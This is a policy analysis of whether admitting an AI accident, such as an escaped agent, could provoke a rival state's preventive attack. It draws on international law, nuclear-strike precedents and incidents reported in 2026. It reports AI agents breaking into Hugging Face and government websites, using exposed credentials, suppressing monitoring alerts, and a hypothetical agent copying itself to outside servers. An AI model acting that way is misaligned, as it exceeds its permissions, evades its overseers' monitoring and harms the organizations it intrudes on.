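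The result about monopolies implies that a state that already had AGI and wanted to remain the only one would be more tempted to attack than a nervous laggard, the attacker people usually imagine. A country that was behind might therefore take the greater risk by admitting an accident, because the leader could learn from its report that the monopoly was about to end. If the United States had AGI and believed that China did not, a Chinese report of an extremely capable escaped agent could be more dangerous to send than a similar American report. At least one analyst has already written that Washington should, in some circumstances, consider striking Chinese data centers before China develops AGI.

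Import AI, a newsletter that covered the RAND research, says the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It describes a dilemma for government advisers, who can either tell leaders how much AI might change the world, which may frighten those leaders into attacking, or say little and hope that AI turns out to be stabilizing. A government with an accident to report faces much the same dilemma, since few things would persuade a skeptical foreign leader of AI's power as quickly as an escaped system.

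Scholars of preventive war, including those whose work Burdette and Demelash build on, generally explain the pressure to attack by how large a shift in power leaders expect, how soon they expect it, how sure they are, whether they can trust the rising state's promises, whether an attack would work, and what the attacker would lose. An admitted accident can affect all of these factors.

Unsuspected skills would make a rival expect a larger shift in power, while poor control would make the system less useful for conquest. As in the earlier formula for a rival's expected harm, the net effect depends on whether the rival fears domination more than the system itself.

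As in Bas and Coe's nuclear model, the danger of an attack grows if the rival thinks little time remains. The government can give the rival more time by stopping the project when it sends the report. A promise to stop later would be less useful.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, on the geopolitical risks of the race to artificial general intelligence, finds that uncertainty about the size and nearness of the danger could make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks. An accident report removes some of that uncertainty. If doubt had been restraining the rival, confirmation of a serious escape would weaken that restraint, but a dull technical account of a badly configured server might calm a rival that had been imagining the worst.

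In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that two states may fight even though both would gain from a settlement, because the rising state cannot commit to not exploiting its strength later. A government that has had an AI accident can promise restraint, but it can hardly also promise that its systems will not escape again, since it did not choose the first escape. Promises about things it controls, such as keeping a data center switched off, would be more believable.

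The rival has to consider whether an attack would reach the AI system. It may also expect a milder diplomatic reaction than usual, because other countries might sympathize with a state that attacked an out-of-control AI.

These effects suggest that an admission is most dangerous when the system is very capable and still running in a known place, and the rival believes that it has little time and that its attack would succeed. Most accidents would not meet all of these conditions, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that war is unlikely.

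### Delaney's estimates

Delaney puts numbers on the sequence of events that the doctrine predicts, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. In December 2025 he gave the following estimates:

1. There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence and no other country had anything similar. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
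2. If China expected this, there is about a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development.
3. If it attacked, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) for the whole sequence. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and he gives reasons for and against each, but no data could settle them.

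Delaney's second estimate, 60%, covers both China's willingness to attack and the chance that the attack works, because he counts an attack only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. His figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes such a delay and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in a major war.

All three numbers concern a race for dominance, so they aren't the odds of an attack after an accident. For an accident, the first number would have to be the chance that China thought the escaped system threatened its survival. Delaney says that a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both countries, and that this would be no better for China than American dominance. But an agent that copies itself to a few outside servers overnight is very far from superintelligence, so after an accident like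 that the chance would presumably be much lower than 70%.

The third estimate might change the other way. Backing down under foreign pressure looks weak, and Delaney worries that American hawks would prevent it. He suggests a president could avoid this by saying the country was slowing down over its own safety concerns. After a public accident, that explanation would be credible and quite possibly true. The United States might also have stopped the project before anyone threatened it, which would leave China with little to demand.

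### How does China see the danger?

Delaney's first estimate depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and outsiders know little about that. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not, for now, see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think using AI across the economy matters as much as having the most powerful model. They also see long-term advantages in open-source models, which other countries can adopt freely. According to Delaney, influential people in China also appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

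These views are about the race and do not show what Chinese officials think of mutual assured AI malfunction. If they are accurate, Beijing would be unlikely to treat an American accident as a sign that the United States was close to dominance. But a bad enough accident may end that skepticism. A government that had doubted the technology would have to revise its views more than one that had expected trouble, and it would have planned less for how to respond.

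Tsinghua CISS, an international security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but warns that instability created in one country can quickly spread to others. It therefore wants AI safety to be an important topic in high-level talks between China and the United States. Someone who holds this view has a good reason to want news of American accidents and to prefer discussing them to launching an attack. Xiao's study of military researchers suggests that Chinese military planners may see things differently.

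### When the system has left the building

Suppose some of the overnight copies in the invented case survive on servers in a dozen countries. Destroying the original data center would leave them running. It might also erase the logs that show where the copies went, and kill or scatter the engineers who know how to recognize one.

An attack might still achieve something if the copies depended on the original site. A large model needs a lot of computing power, so copies on ordinary rented servers might run slowly or not at all, and the data center might be the only place where the system could train a successor. But the operators could stop the system from using the data center by cutting the power, which would be quicker and safer than a missile. The rival's attack would help only if the operators could not or would not do this. A government that reports an accident should therefore say early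 in the notice whether the machines are off, and offer some evidence.

Attacking the copies would be harder. They would be running on servers owned by companies in many countries, perhaps including the rival's allies and the rival itself. The rival would risk a quarrel with another government each time it disabled a foreign server, and if it missed even one copy, the system might spread again. The attacks could also disrupt hospitals, banks or anyone else who rented space on the same machines.

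States may not know whom to blame. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American national security officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it.

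An admission would tell other governments which laboratory the agents came from and whom to call. The laboratory's staff would know how the system had behaved before, which accounts and servers it had used, and perhaps how to tell a live copy from an ordinary program. A rival that bombed the laboratory would lose the people best able to tell it which of its own machines to check.

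## Have disclosures supplied the grounds for attacks before?

A government that attacked another country's AI project would have to justify itself to its allies, and probably to the United Nations Security Council. If the target had recently admitted losing control of an AI system, the attacker could quote the admission. How much the quotation would help depends on international law and on how governments reacted to earlier preventive attacks, most of which hit nuclear programs.

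### Self-defense

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". An AI system that escaped and shut down foreign hospitals might do as much harm as an armed attack, but the incident would not clearly count as one.

The law is unsettled even for ordinary hacking (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021, *The Plea of Necessity*). Governments widely accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if it injures people or destroys things. By 2021 only France had openly said that an operation could qualify without doing either, for example by crippling a financial system. The International Court of Justice reserves the term for the "most grave" uses of force, while the United States applies it to any use of force. Lawyers also disagree about attackers not backed by a state. Many governments accepted a right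 of self-defense against such groups after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but the Court has since seemed reluctant to accept it. An escaped AI agent fits the law even less well than a terrorist group does, because no person ordered the attack.

Many governments also claim a right to act shortly before an attack. The traditional test comes from a raid in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a boat carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". American and Australian officials have more recently favored a looser test, under which a state may act when its last chance to prevent an attack is about to pass.

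The looser test would appeal to a government that feared an intelligence recursion, since it could argue that waiting until next month would be too late. But both tests require an armed attack to be on its way. A notice that a system has escaped is evidence of a failure, and it would suggest a coming attack only if the system had been built for military hacking or was already acting against the rival's networks. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that sabotage is self-defense, but that would also require an armed attack to be on its way. The law therefore gives some support to preemptive attacks but very little to preventive ones.

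A rival might instead call its response a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state obey the law. It is allowed only if the other state broke the law first and the response is roughly proportionate to the injury. An accident at a private company is not normally an act of its government. However, many governments, including Germany's but not Israel's, accept a duty of "due diligence" to do what they feasibly can to stop cyber operations on their territory that seriously harm others. An admission would prove that the government knew about the problem, but a government that had also shut the system down would have a good defense against a charge of negligence.

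The state could also plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event made it impossible to comply with the law. The plea fails if the state's own conduct produced the situation, though an honest mistake does not necessarily defeat it. A government that had knowingly let a laboratory test dangerous agents on a poorly isolated network would struggle to use this plea.

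### The plea of necessity

Necessity is a better fit for AI accidents. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, lets a state excuse an act that would otherwise be unlawful if all of the following are true:

1. The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
2. It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects, or of the international community as a whole.
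3. The rule that the state is breaking does not itself exclude the plea.
4. The state did not contribute to the situation.

Under Article 26, such a plea also cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no state may set aside. Examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and torture.

Unlike a countermeasure, the plea of necessity doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. Arimatsu and Schmitt call it "agnostic as to the source of the harm", so a government could invoke it without establishing whether an escaped AI agent had acted for a state, a company or nobody.

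An admission could most help a state prove the peril. The state must establish the peril objectively, not just believe that something terrible might happen. Spies' guesses about a foreign laboratory could easily fall short, but an official notice that an AI system is running in a dozen countries and that its makers cannot stop it would probably be enough. The harm does not have to be minutes away, since the International Court of Justice said in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube that a distant peril could be "imminent" if it was already certain to happen.

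Suppose some of the overnight copies in the invented case are running on rented servers in a third country and probing the rival's power grid. Neither the laboratory nor the host government can stop them, so the rival breaks into the servers and deletes the copies. This may violate the host's sovereignty, but the plea would be reasonably strong because the deletion protects the power grid, nobody else could have acted in time, and the host has lost only the use of a few machines. On the British view, the deletion might not even be a breach, because the United Kingdom has questioned whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace.

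A missile strike on the original data center would be much harder to defend. The operators could cut the power instead, so a strike would not be the only way to address the danger. It might also kill people and destroy the country's most valuable computing site, which would impair an essential interest. Arimatsu and Schmitt stress that the plea then fails even if the danger to the attacker is far greater. A strike is also a use of force, which many lawyers consider lawful only in self-defense, with the Security Council's authorization, or with the target's consent. A large enough strike would be aggression, which cannot be excused under Article 26.

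The "only way" condition gives a government a legal reason to offer help in the same message as the admission. If the country where the dangerous operation started is willing and able to stop it, the threatened state cannot plead necessity for acting alone. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state must also accept effective help from countries that have no duty to give it, although a minority thought the state need consider only its own abilities. An admission alone could therefore give a rival evidence for a plea of necessity, but adding a working offer of help could defeat that plea. The government would have to follow through on the offer, because the rival could cite unanswered requests for help as proof that it had no other choice.

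A rival would also lose the plea if it had contributed substantially to the accident by tampering with the system, though this would be hard to prove.

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can ever excuse force. Some of the Tallinn experts thought it couldn't, because force by definition harms another state's essential interests. Others would allow it in limited circumstances, since a state might otherwise have no lawful response to an operation that falls short of an armed attack or that it cannot trace to anyone. They also noted that permanently disabling a computer system can count as force even if nothing is destroyed, which could apply to a rival that wiped servers beyond repair. Arimatsu and Schmitt do not think Article 26 settles the question, because the ban on aggression is peremptory but not every use of force is aggression.

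Governments that discuss the plea tend to have much larger emergencies in mind than a single break-in. The Netherlands gives the examples of virtually the whole internet becoming inaccessible and severe shocks to financial markets. France has not ruled out using the plea against a serious and imminent cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack. An agent's theft of files from one company would be far less serious than the Dutch examples, even if its makers openly admitted it.

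Other lawyers worry about abuse. *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place* argues that necessity, as customary law now defines it, is a problem for the rule of law in cyber emergencies, and considers replacing it with a written emergency regime. Germany pleaded necessity as early as 1914, when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out a further difficulty, that a response can be lawful toward one state and still wrong others, for example by shutting down infrastructure on which a whole region depends. A rival that attacked copies of an AI in a dozen countries would need a legal excuse for each country.

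### Two reactors, one inspected and one hidden

No government has yet attacked a rival's AI laboratory over an accident, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear sites. These show how attackers react to openness and to secrecy, although those attackers feared a weapon rather than an accident.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected it. Iraq had therefore disclosed a good deal to France and the agency. Israel's leaders still expected Saddam Hussein to use the reactor to make bombs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, attributes this partly to the history of war between the two countries, which made even an inspected reactor look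 threatening. Iraq's hostile statements about Israel added to the perceived threat.

Iraq's openness does not seem to have provoked the attack either. Israel had approached Iran about a joint strike on Iraqi nuclear sites as early as 1977. Iranian aircraft also bombed Osirak in 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. Openness may have helped Israel choose when to attack. The Israeli government said it had struck before the reactor started up, to avoid spreading radioactive material over Baghdad, and a start-up date is easier to learn when foreign contractors are building the plant.

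Israel claimed self-defense. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The IAEA's director general said the raid was also an attack on the agency's inspection system. Iraq's openness helped it win the legal argument after the raid had destroyed the reactor.

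In September 2007 Israel bombed another reactor, at al Kibar in Syria. Syria was building it with North Korean help and had not declared it to the IAEA, so the only disclosures before the attack were between Israel and the United States. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without a warning or a public justification. Israel bombed it anyway, and few leaders condemned the attack. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more.

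Secrecy did not protect Syria from Israel's raid, and it probably reduced foreign sympathy for the country. The comparison with Iraq is imperfect, because Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for years and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so foreign governments could avoid taking a position. Still, the two cases suggest that openness affects how the world judges an attack more than whether it happens. The same might be true for a government that reports an AI accident.

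### Iran before and after June 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their doctrine to the case of Iran, which at first looks like a disclosure that led to an attack. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined the 12-day war.

The finding probably did not cause the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the day of the attack that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally chosen a date in April 2025. Leaders have reason to present their decisions as deliberate, but an air campaign of that size could not have been planned overnight. A 60-day limit that President Donald Trump had set for negotiations with Iran also ran out on 12 June, so the timing has at least one other explanation. The finding largely concerned undeclared nuclear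 material and activities that had been in dispute for years, so it is unlikely to have surprised Israeli intelligence. It may have made the attack easier to defend abroad, since an international body had just found Iran at fault.

Iran made a less-noticed disclosure of its own that week. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. The attacks prevented the visit. Israel could not have planned its campaign around a one-day-old declaration, so the timing is not evidence that declaring a site leads to an attack. But other governments might remember only that the attacks followed the declaration.

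Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and again hit nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for not complying with its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had not seen the bombed sites by mid-November.

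Iran gives the attacks as its reason for refusing inspections. It told the IAEA that inspections would not resume while the United States was threatening it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Its foreign ministry spokesman complained that Iran had been attacked twice during negotiations and that some of the targets were under IAEA inspection, according to Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in blaming others for its refusal, and the agency had complained about poor cooperation long before the attacks. Even so, the refusal counts against the argument that the threat of attack persuades states to open up, though a threat may work until someone carries it out.

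On 15 November, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, gave a more specific reason, saying the IAEA had probably requested access to find out how well American weapons had worked. *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports no evidence from him about the agency's motives. But the worry is a real instance of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a report describing what had survived would help anyone planning another raid.

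The attackers have also lost information about Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the first war began, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the agency no longer knows what has become of this uranium, and JNS reports that it does not know the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan. Similarly, a state that bombed a rival's AI laboratory after an honest accident report should expect the rival not to disclose the next accident.

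### The accident the Soviet Union concealed

The closest historical parallel to an AI accident that would expose a forbidden project is the 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. That April, a military laboratory released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people downwind died. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. Explaining the accident would have revealed that it was breaking the treaty, so it blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

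The United States suspected the truth within a year. In March 1980 it privately asked the Soviet government for an explanation, then raised the matter publicly while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva. The Soviet government repeated its story about meat. The United States pressed for consultations under the treaty and, in official reports over the following years, accused the Soviet Union of violating it. It did not file a formal complaint with the Security Council, and there is no known sign that it considered attacking the laboratory.

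This happened less than three months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, when relations between the two countries were bad. If a suspicious accident were enough to provoke an attack, 1980 would have been a likely year for it. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the case mainly shows that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a biological laboratory. It is less reassuring for a country without such an arsenal.

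Concealment worked rather well for the Soviet government. Some prominent American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the secret weapons program continued through the 1980s. Under the earlier models, silence and denial should have led American officials to assume the worst, because they knew that something had happened. Some did, but others accepted an innocent explanation they could not check. A government running a forbidden AI project might expect to get away with a similar story, such as that an escaped agent was the work of criminals.

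In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia conceded that the Soviet military was responsible for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Later that year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to each other's non-military biological sites. The admission led to inspection, but it came 13 years late, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and from a leader who could blame his predecessors. It is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if Moscow had told the truth in 1979.

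### What has led states to attack nuclear programs

A few famous cases can mislead, so a broader study is useful. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled a dataset of every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In the 2009 version of the paper, they called their work the first large statistical analysis of when states use force to control proliferation.

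They tested whether attacks depend on how threatened a state feels by another's acquisition of the bomb. Three things raised the threat in their theory, and the statistics broadly supported it:

- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state developing the weapon was highly autocratic.
- The two states had different foreign policy interests.

The study found very little support for the main alternatives. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and the prospect of international condemnation apparently didn't either. States that felt threatened enough would accept serious consequences.

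Some individual cases appear to contradict this. In his later survey, Fuhrmann reports that the United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean nuclear sites partly because of the likely military consequences, and that Indian officials dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because they feared condemnation. He acknowledges that many such considerations were insignificant in the statistical analysis. Attacks on nuclear programs are rare, however, so the statistics may miss a real effect. The case evidence is also uncertain, because officials who decide against a raid may later give a more respectable reason than their real one.

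The study is of limited reassurance to China or the United States, because it covers only targets without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey includes some nuclear-armed targets. For example, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War. But the survey contains no peacetime strike on the nuclear facilities of a state that had nuclear weapons. The absence of such strikes is probably more relevant to an AI accident in China or the United States than the finding that retaliation does not deter attacks.

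If the three factors carry over to AI, an admission would be most dangerous between states that have fought each other and distrust each other's governments. An accident in China's closed political system might alarm American strategists more than one at home, but Chinese leaders would not necessarily find American democracy reassuring.

Fuhrmann also describes what alarmed the potential attackers in several lesser-known cases:

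| Target | What raised the alarm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | American officials feared that China would soon have the bomb | The United States considered bombing and sabotage but did neither |
| South Africa, 1970s | The Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test | Moscow asked Washington to help attack a nuclear plant, without success |
| Iraq, 1993 | Iraq would not fully comply with UN inspections | American missiles hit a uranium enrichment plant |
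| North Korea, 1994 | Inspectors found irregularities, and North Korea announced that it would leave the main treaty against nuclear proliferation | The United States prepared to risk war, but a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis |

In Iraq and North Korea, trouble began when the government seemed to be hiding something from inspectors. Neither government had volunteered the information that alarmed the United States. These cases support the warning that being caught hiding something can be more dangerous than admitting it, although both countries were already suspected of building weapons.

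### Has an admitted accident ever led to an attack?

None of the cases in Fuhrmann's survey began with an admitted accident, and there seems to be no clear example elsewhere of a state attacking a rival's project because the rival had reported an accident. The Soviet Union acknowledged the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in 1986, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Other governments responded with anger, offers of help and new treaties on reporting accidents.

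The absence of such attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. A burning power plant gave nobody a motive to attack, and states have rarely admitted accidents in projects that a rival wanted to destroy. If there had been five such admissions, each with a 45% chance of provoking an attack, there would still have been about a 5% chance (0.55^5) that none of them did. There are fewer than five good cases, so the historical record cannot rule out a considerable risk.

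The closest thing to an attack following an openly known accident was Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, in March 1967. The ship had run aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and was spilling oil toward the English coast. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said the bombing was a last resort. No country protested, and governments later agreed on a convention to cover such emergencies.

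Deleting an escaped agent from an unattended server would partly resemble Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, in that the owner has lost control, the harm is spreading, and the thing destroyed has little value left. Attacking a working AI laboratory would be more like bombing the shipyard that built the tanker, which Britain had no reason to do.

Unannounced accidents may be more likely to provoke an attack. In 1946 American military aircraft twice entered Yugoslav airspace without permission, and Yugoslav air defenses attacked them. The United States protested that the pilots had only been trying to escape extreme danger. Yugoslavia replied that the flights were too frequent to be accidental. Its leader, Marshal Tito, nevertheless ordered his forces to stop firing on such aircraft. He did so on the understanding that the United States would prevent the flights except in an emergency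 or bad weather, for which the two governments could make arrangements.

The explanation reached Yugoslavia after the shooting, and a government that keeps quiet about an escaped AI agent risks explaining itself too late in the same way. But Yugoslavia's complaint about how often the intrusions happened applies to AI as well. A rival may accept that one intrusion, or perhaps two, was an accident, but a government that has already apologized for three will find the fourth much harder to explain.

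## How did governments respond to the AI accidents disclosed in 2026?

In 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of accidents, some of which reached government computers. Governments demanded explanations and opened investigations, and California sued. As of early December, no government appears to have attacked an AI project over one of these disclosures or publicly cited one to justify an attack. The disclosures are the closest thing so far to a test of whether admitting an AI accident invites an attack.

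| Accident | Who disclosed it, and to whom | Delay | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | 8 days for OpenAI | Inquiries by US states and a senator, then California's lawsuit |
| Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests dating back to April | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest tests | An Australian Senate inquiry called Anthropic's chief executive |
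| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare statistics in Australia, 18 June | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September | 84 days | A parliamentary hearing and a government task force |

### OpenAI's account kept growing

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, almost a week after the intrusion ended. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already canceled them. The public knew about the break-in by then, so OpenAI's admission mainly revealed who was responsible and what its unreleased models could do.

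A week later, in an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated the experimental model involved in the accident and had found nothing else as severe. It also mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials at other services.

Three later figures each made the July update look less complete. In late September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organizations, including governments and universities, as Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. By early October it had informed more than 100, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In November California alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues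 OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These figures count different things, so they don't measure how fast the problem grew.

OpenAI may have been entirely honest in July. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. A government that reports an accident within hours will know much less than OpenAI did after a week, and it will probably have to correct its first notice several times. A suspicious rival could take each correction as a sign that the government had been hiding something. The government could reduce this risk by saying in the first notice what its engineers have not yet checked.

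Outside experts examined only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis by two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, which appeared on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the Medicare breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed in the weeks before the intrusion, some of which also fell outside those dates. If a government offered a rival a similar review of its own accident, the rival would want to know who had chosen the dates.

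OpenAI's admission may also have helped other developers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Laboratories in other countries could learn from a public admission too.

### Australia objected to the delay

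The breach of Australia's Medicare system is the clearest case of an AI accident that affected a foreign government. An OpenAI agent opened non-public health statistics, though OpenAI said it had not reached personal health records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but waited until 10 September to email a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks after the email. He called the breach "unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

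On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The fear of admitting an accident rests partly on the assumption that the other government doesn't already know about it, and in this case that was probably true.

Much of the Australian anger was about the delay. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Officials would also be tempted to wait after an accident in a national project, especially if an error in the first notice could frighten a rival. But Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". When an agent hacked another target in Australia some weeks later, the company alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

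OpenAI had also told the wrong people. Kwon said his colleagues had written to technical staff because they saw the breach as a technical matter, and he accepted that they should have gone directly to ministers. In a crisis between rivals, the same mistake could leave a warning unread in an agency's inbox while the military investigates an unexplained intrusion.

Australia set up a task force, began examining whether the breach broke its laws, and is considering whether to require reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Technology policy experts cited by Reuters think the breach could lead to tougher AI laws and further strain relations with the United States. But the government still wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which gives it a reason to settle the matter through regulation.

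### American officials used OpenAI's own words

The US government was also affected. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with Securities and Exchange Commission websites and accessed public Census Bureau data. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the research lab Transluce found a more serious incident the same day, in which agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found suspicious activity on other government sites, but could not clearly trace some of it to OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore discover some accidents from traces on the open internet, which makes silence a less reliable way to hide them.

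These American victims could make it easier for a foreign government to believe that the intrusions were accidental, since the United States would have little reason to use a secret cyberweapon on the Department of Education's civil rights office. A state that admits an accident could make its account more believable by also reporting the damage at home, although a very suspicious rival might think the state had staged it.

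*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might enter government systems unintentionally. That month, 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of the demand, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI describes the model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. If officials in OpenAI's own country can blur the difference between an internal prototype and a released model, a foreign ministry working from a translated notice might misunderstand the incident more seriously.

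In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The same month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies. The commission's investigation reportedly began before OpenAI admitted its role in July, so the admission may not have caused it.

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he pointed to nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about cyberattacks that use AI. The suit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside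 the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The lawsuit is the closest thing in 2026 to the feared outcome, because an authority used a developer's admissions to justify hostile action against it. OpenAI complained that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. But Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency, and the gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80 acknowledged ones helps his case. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably regret what it left out as much as some of what it published.

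### Beijing and Moscow made no public threats

On 17 September, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and used it to exchange messages. According to *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), an account of the article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the ministry wanted agents that cross their limits to be stopped at once and the records preserved. It also complained that the companies involved had identified the abnormal activity within weeks but had not promptly disclosed the details or issued a specific warning. It said that, as a result, similar behavior reportedly appeared on another foreign platform within months.

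The ministry, an intelligence agency, publicly criticized the delay, much as Australia did, but did not publicly threaten the American laboratory over its loss of control. The ministry's public article is weak evidence of its secret plans, and it had an obvious interest in embarrassing an American company.

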